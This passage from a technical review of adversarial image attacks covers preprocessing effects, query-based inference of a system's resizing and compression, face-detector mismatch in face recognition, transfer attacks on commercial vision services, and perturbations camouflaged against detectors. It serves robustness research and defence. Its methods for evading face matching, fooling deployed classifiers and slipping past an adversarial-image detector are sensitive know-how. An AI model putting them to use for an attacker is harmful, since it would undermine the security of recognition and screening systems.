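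Although the theory failed, LGC is still useful for sorting surrogates. Jiang and Chen use it in a rule that turns DI off if a surrogate's average LGC exceeds 0.92 and otherwise sets p to 0.8. The rule chose the right direction for all seven ImageNet surrogates, compared with two for the theory-based predictor, although one of the seven effects was too small to distinguish from zero.

The rule did worse on CIFAR-100, where it was right on three of seven surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the threshold fell in the middle of the four standard networks' values, so the rule classified two of them as robust. Applying the rule to each image separately scored 7.4 points lower on ViT-B/16 and 6.4 points lower on ConvNeXt-B than using DI for every image.

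Checking whether the surrogate had adversarial training works as well as LGC, since each method was right in 21 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. LGC could still help with a downloaded network whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen did not test such a case. A researcher evaluating a defence can more simply run the attack with and without DI and report the higher success rate. An attacker who cannot query the target could make the same comparison on other models, preferably both standard and robust ones.

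## Tests of whole systems and deployed services

In most experiments so far, researchers put one preprocessor in front of a network they had chosen. A deployed system may resize, crop and compress an image in turn, and an attacker often has to guess the settings.

### The cost of not knowing the pipeline

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect of knowing the preprocessor with attacks that query the target. Their attacker has no surrogate and sees only the label the system returns. The attack finds a point where the label changes, then moves along that boundary to get as close as it can to the original image. Nothing has to transfer between models, so the results isolate the effect of this knowledge. They do not show how often a perturbation made on a surrogate would succeed.

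The target was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and each attack could send 5,000 queries per image. The table gives results for HopSkipJump, the strongest untargeted attack in the study, with its settings tuned for each case. Each figure is the average Euclidean length of the perturbation over 1,000 images, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger figure means a weaker attack.

| Preprocessor | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
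|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 colour levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The arithmetic for a crop also explains the nearest-neighbour result. The resizer copies about one pixel in 21, so an evenly spread perturbation must be √21, or about 4.6, times as long to deliver the same change to the model. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives 16.6, almost exactly what the unaware attacker needed. An aware attacker avoids this waste and needs a perturbation hardly longer than with no preprocessor.

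Knowing about bilinear resizing helps the attacker a great deal, but the perturbation must still be longer than against the network alone (6.0 compared with 3.6). If the resizing weighted four input pixels equally, the length would double. Unequal weights increase it less, which is consistent with the measured increase of about two thirds.

With JPEG at quality 60, the aware attacker needed a perturbation of length only 1.5, less than half the length needed without compression. A transformation that the attacker knows can therefore make a system easier to attack than the network alone. Sitawarin and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible reason is that they measure the perturbation before compression, and JPEG can enlarge a well-chosen change by rounding it up to a full quantisation step. The length needed fell from 2.8 at quality 100 to 2.3 at quality 80 and 1.5 at quality 60,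 as we would expect if coarser rounding enlarges the change more. But compression also damages the picture, which may bring it closer to a wrong label before the attack begins, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

Not every attack benefited from JPEG compression. QEBA, a targeted attack that searches for perturbations in a smaller space, needed a perturbation of length 19.1 against the network alone. Against the network with JPEG compression at quality 60, it needed 21.0 when it took the compression into account and 52.7 when it did not.

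The attack's settings matter nearly as much as the preprocessor. According to the paper's abstract, a preprocessor can make existing attacks up to seven times less effective, which matches the results for HopSkipJump with its default settings. Against nearest-neighbour resizing, the unaware attacker needed 28.5 with those settings and 16.5 after tuning. Tuning mattered even more for the aware attack on JPEG at quality 60, which needed 22.2 with the default settings, not far below the unaware attack's 29.2.

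In tests with QEBA, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack did not catch up with the aware one even with 50,000.

### Several preprocessors in a row

Real pipelines usually combine these steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues tested targeted QEBA against three combinations. As a baseline, the attack's perturbation had a length of 19.1 against the network with no preprocessing.

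| Pipeline | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 512 to 224, round to 64 colour levels | 89.8 | 49.0 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 256 levels | 122.4 | 97.9 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |

Accounting for the preprocessing helped the attacker in all three cases, but the perturbations still had to be about 2.6 to 8 times as long as for the bare network. The abstract's claim that aware attacks recover their full effectiveness holds for some single preprocessors but not for these chains. For a 1024×1024 colour image, a perturbation of length 153.7 typically changes each pixel value by about 22 levels, which is more than the 16 that most transfer experiments allow.

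The paper gives no reason for the gap. An attacker can work backwards through cropping and resizing but not through rounding or JPEG. With those two steps, the attack has to search among full-size images for changes that survive all the processing, and this search may be less effective. These figures measure the perturbations one method found with 5,000 queries, not the shortest that exist.

### Inferring a preprocessor from the answers

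An attacker who can query a system may be able to work out how it preprocesses images. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing the preprocessor and testing the guess. They start with a pair of nearly identical images that the system labels differently, so almost any further change is likely to alter one of the labels. They then make changes that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the model receives the same input as before and both labels stay the same, so a changed label rules the guess out.

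They tested the method on public models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, because most of these models include a description of their preprocessing against which to check the method's answer. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classifiers.

| What the attacker had to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of typical settings | 49 |
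| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |

The typical settings covered seven sizes and two interpolation methods. For arbitrary resizing, the number of queries varied widely (standard deviation 543). Even 632 queries is far fewer than the 5,000 the attack itself used on each image, and the attacker has to find the preprocessor only once. Keeping the input size secret therefore offers little protection against someone who can send queries.

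The method can only confirm a preprocessor that is on the attacker's list. It also relies on the system giving the same image the same label every time, which a system with random preprocessing might not do.

A transfer attacker who sends no trial queries gives up this source of information and has to guess the pipeline. A recent study of face recognition directly measured how much a wrong guess reduces the attack's success.

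### The wrong face detector

A face-recognition system first runs a detector to find the face in a photograph, then crops the image to the face, aligns it and shrinks it to a fixed size. A network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To compare two photographs, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it reports that they show the same person.

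In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker and the target the same embedding network, ArcFace, and varied only the preprocessing. The attacks try to stop a photograph from matching others of the same person, which people might want for privacy. The researchers used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven face detectors and three attacks.

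When both sides used the same detector, at least 99% of the adversarial images avoided a match. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of one of the attacks, LowKey, when the two sides used different detectors. LowKey had a budget of 8 levels per pixel.

| Detector used in the attack | Target: MTCNN | Target: OpenCV | Target: Dlib | Target: Centerface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 94 |
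| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 83 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 100 |

The worst mismatch cut success from 100% to 22%, even though the network's weights were the same. Other mismatches had little effect. Three of the detectors, MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, crop faces in similar ways, and LowKey images made with any one of them succeeded at least 98% of the time on the other two.

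The losses also depend on the direction of transfer. Images made with MTCNN succeeded 96% of the time against Dlib, while images made with Dlib succeeded only 53% of the time against MTCNN. Crop size may explain this, because the attack changes few or no pixels outside its own crop, so a target network with a larger crop also receives unaltered parts of the face. Croft and colleagues measured how much the crops overlap, but in the attacks they examined, which were made with Centerface, overlap explained only 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

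Success rates are hard to compare across targets because each system has its own matching threshold. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average similarity to the original photograph of 0.39 on the OpenCV system and 0.56 on the Dlib system. The attack moved the embedding further on OpenCV, yet it succeeded less often there. When the attack and the target used the same detector, the average similarity was −0.58, so a detector mismatch can undo most of the attack's effect on the embedding even where the success rate barely falls.

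#### Interpolation

The choice of interpolation mattered much less. Croft and colleagues tried all sixteen pairings of nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation (which averages all the pixels that each new pixel covers). For LowKey, the average similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59. Sitawarin and colleagues found much larger effects from resizing, but their unaware attacker ignored the resizer entirely, whereas every attacker in Croft and colleagues' tests allowed for some form of shrinking. Knowing that the target shrinks the image seems to matter more than knowing which interpolation method it uses.

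One result in the same data does not fit this conclusion. When the momentum attack used nearest-neighbour interpolation, it had almost no effect on the three other kinds of target, with a similarity of 0.99. Nearest-neighbour resizing passes a gradient back only to the pixels it copies, and the averaging in the other methods would dilute such scattered changes. LowKey may have avoided this problem because it also blurs the image during the attack, which spreads the gradient to neighbouring pixels. Dilution doesn't explain why the momentum attack also failed when the target used nearest-neighbour interpolation, with a similarity of 0.87. Croft and colleagues do not discuss the failure.

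#### Optimising over several detectors

Croft and colleagues then applied expectation over transformation to a face pipeline, averaging the loss over nine preprocessors at each step. Five used crops from randomly chosen detectors and four used random resizing. They compared this with the same attacks using MTCNN alone.

| Attack | OpenCV target, before | OpenCV target, after | Dlib target, before | Dlib target, after |
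|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Momentum | 69% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| TIP-IM | 84% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The method recovered most of the loss against OpenCV, but about one in ten images still failed to avoid a match. TIP-IM, which already rotates and distorts the image at random, gained the least. The added variety weakened LowKey when the target used MTCNN, raising the similarity from −0.58 to −0.17, though its success rate there stayed at 100%.

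These gains may be larger than an attacker could expect against an unfamiliar system. The attack used detectors from the same software library as the targets' detectors, so the attacker had probably prepared for the target's crop. Croft and colleagues did not hold out a detector for testing. They also gave the new attack nine preprocessed copies per step but did not give the original attacks as many, so some of the improvement may come from a steadier gradient.

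#### A crop that moves with the attack

In these comparisons, the target cropped each adversarial image exactly where it would have cropped the original. A real system would run its detector again on the altered photograph. When Croft and colleagues did this with MTCNN on both sides, the perturbation shifted the detected face slightly, so the old and new crops overlapped by 93% to 94%. This shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and the momentum attack's from −0.16 to zero.

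Unlike a fixed central crop, a face detector's crop depends on the image's content, including the perturbation. An attacker who knows the detector and the network exactly can therefore still design the perturbation for the wrong crop, unless the attack also accounts for how the perturbation might change the crop.

### Attacks on commercial services

Commercial image-labelling services reveal even less about their pipelines. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested targeted transfer attacks on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They have since revised the paper, and all figures here come from its third version.

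S4ST derives from input diversity. In most steps it either shrinks the image and pads it, or enlarges part of it to fill the frame. It also changes the colours or flips the image, and scales separate blocks by different amounts. Liu and colleagues chose its settings by testing attacks on transformed copies of the surrogate, without feedback from any target.

They attacked each service with 500 images, made from 100 photographs and five target labels, such as "goose" and "parachute". The main surrogate was a standard ResNet-50. CFM mixes features from other images into the surrogate's calculations, and SASD-WS trains the surrogate further on 1.2 million images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

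| Attack | Google Cloud Vision | Microsoft Azure | Baidu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 39.0 | 58.6 | 85.0 | 60.9 |
| SASD-WS | 51.0 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| S4ST, one surrogate | 55.0 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 69.6 |
| S4ST, several surrogates | 86.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 91.7 |

Using several surrogates raised the average by 22 points. S4ST's average was only 1.3 points higher than SASD-WS's, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and SASD-WS did better on Baidu.

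Liu and colleagues used a fairly generous success criterion. These services return a list of labels, and an attack counted as successful if the target label appeared anywhere in the list, even alongside the correct label. They also accepted related labels chosen in advance, such as "ducks" for "goose" on Google's service. Zhao and colleagues counted changes to the top label in their untargeted test of Google's service, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

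As a control, Liu and colleagues sent unaltered photographs to Baidu, which never returned a target label, so the perturbations evidently caused the successful attacks on that service. Liu and colleagues report no such control for Google or Microsoft.

The results show that perturbations from public models can survive whatever these services do to an image. It is unclear how much the transformations contributed, because CFM and SASD-WS also used forms of input diversity, and Liu and colleagues did not test the services with an attack that used no transformations.

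Tests of deployed services can't separate the preprocessor's effect from the model's. A success rate of 55% on Google's service could mean that the preprocessor has no effect and the model resists 45% of the images, or that every image would fool the model without the preprocessor, which stops 45% of them from working. The difference between Google's and Baidu's results might come from their models, their preprocessors, the labels they use or the related labels that the researchers accepted. An operator can also change its model, preprocessor or labels without notice, so a later test may give a different result for reasons outsiders can't check.

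Researchers can recover some of this information with extra queries. They could compress or resize images without adversarial changes, then submit them to see how sensitive the service's labels are to those operations. Inferring the preprocessor, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, would reveal more, but a closed service provides no description of its preprocessing to check the result against. Controlled experiments like the face-recognition study are still the clearest way to tell the two causes apart.

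### Why scaling might transfer so well

Tests on open models show more clearly what scaling adds. Liu and colleagues attacked 14 standard networks from a ResNet-50 surrogate, with a budget of 16/255 and 900 steps. Without a transformation, the targeted attack succeeded on an average of 0.8% of images. Input diversity raised this to 22.4% with its usual settings and to 36.6% with a wider range of sizes. S4ST's scaling alone reached 58.2%, and the full method reached 83.0%.

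Simple scaling did better than any other single transformation tested. Its best average was 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for perspective changes.

Liu and colleagues offer two reasons why classifiers tolerate changes in an object's size. Photographs show objects at many sizes, so any good classifier has to recognise them at various scales. Developers also commonly train classifiers on random crops enlarged to a standard size, which teaches many networks the same tolerance. A perturbation that still works when the image is resized may therefore depend on features that many networks share.

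They tested the second reason on three ResNet-50 networks, one trained with the usual random crops, one with milder crops and one with none. Surrogates trained with weaker cropping produced perturbations that transferred less well, and targets trained with weaker cropping were harder to fool. But scaling-based attacks transferred best even from the network trained without random crops, which suggests that the variety in the photographs themselves also matters.

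The three networks also differed in accuracy. Without random crops, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0%, so a generally weaker surrogate might explain part of the loss in transfer. The experiment also covers only one architecture.

Face-recognition datasets usually show faces aligned and at nearly the same size. Liu and colleagues found that networks for comparing faces tolerated a narrower range of scaling, which fits their explanation. The attack worked well after they reduced the maximum scaling factor from 1.7 to 1.4 and dropped the colour and block changes, so settings tuned on ordinary photographs may not suit a different kind of system.

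All the surrogates in their main comparisons were standard networks, so their account neither contradicts nor explains Jiang and Chen's finding that resizing reduces transfer from adversarially trained surrogates.

S4ST's perturbations also withstood JPEG compression, which is not among the transformations S4ST uses. Liu and colleagues compressed the finished adversarial images at various quality settings and gave them to three networks. They report that the attack remained effective even when compression was heavy enough to reduce the networks' accuracy on ordinary images.

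### Images that turn adversarial after processing

A preprocessor can also help the attacker. Image-scaling attacks use the resizer to turn one picture into another, but anyone who looks at the shrunken image can see the change.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, describe images that look the same to a person before and after scaling or compression. A checking model is likely to label such an image correctly before this processing, but the target model is likely to mislabel it afterwards. The perturbation has one part that fools the target and another that masks the first, and processing weakens the masking part more.

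The attacker doesn't know the target's exact preprocessor and computes the perturbation on a surrogate model with a budget of 16/255. By default, the tests used 448×448 images and JPEG at quality 50. Before processing, standard checking models correctly labelled just over 63% of the images on average, and adversarially trained ones about 84%. A detector designed to spot adversarial images missed 89.2% of them, about four times the rate for earlier attacks.

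After processing, the attack's success rate on eight "robust" models averaged as much as 96.3%, 13.5 points higher than the best earlier attack's. But half of those models, including ordinary versions of Inception and ResNet, had no adversarial training. On standard models, with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the attack beat block shuffle and rotation by 4.8 points.

The comparison with earlier attacks may also be uneven. Zou and colleagues define success for their own images after scaling and compression, but for the other attacks they refer only to the adversarial images, without saying whether these were processed. If they were not, processing could not have weakened those attacks, but it also could not have caused extra mistakes.

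With standard checking models, the camouflage failed on more than a third of images because the models mislabelled them before any processing. It also works only if the checker examines the file in its original form. A checker with a fixed input size would have to shrink the image first, which might trigger the attack.

Once processed, these images act like ordinary adversarial images, which the detector in the study caught far more often. An operator can therefore remove most of the camouflage's advantage by running the detector on the pixels the model receives, after all resizing and compression.
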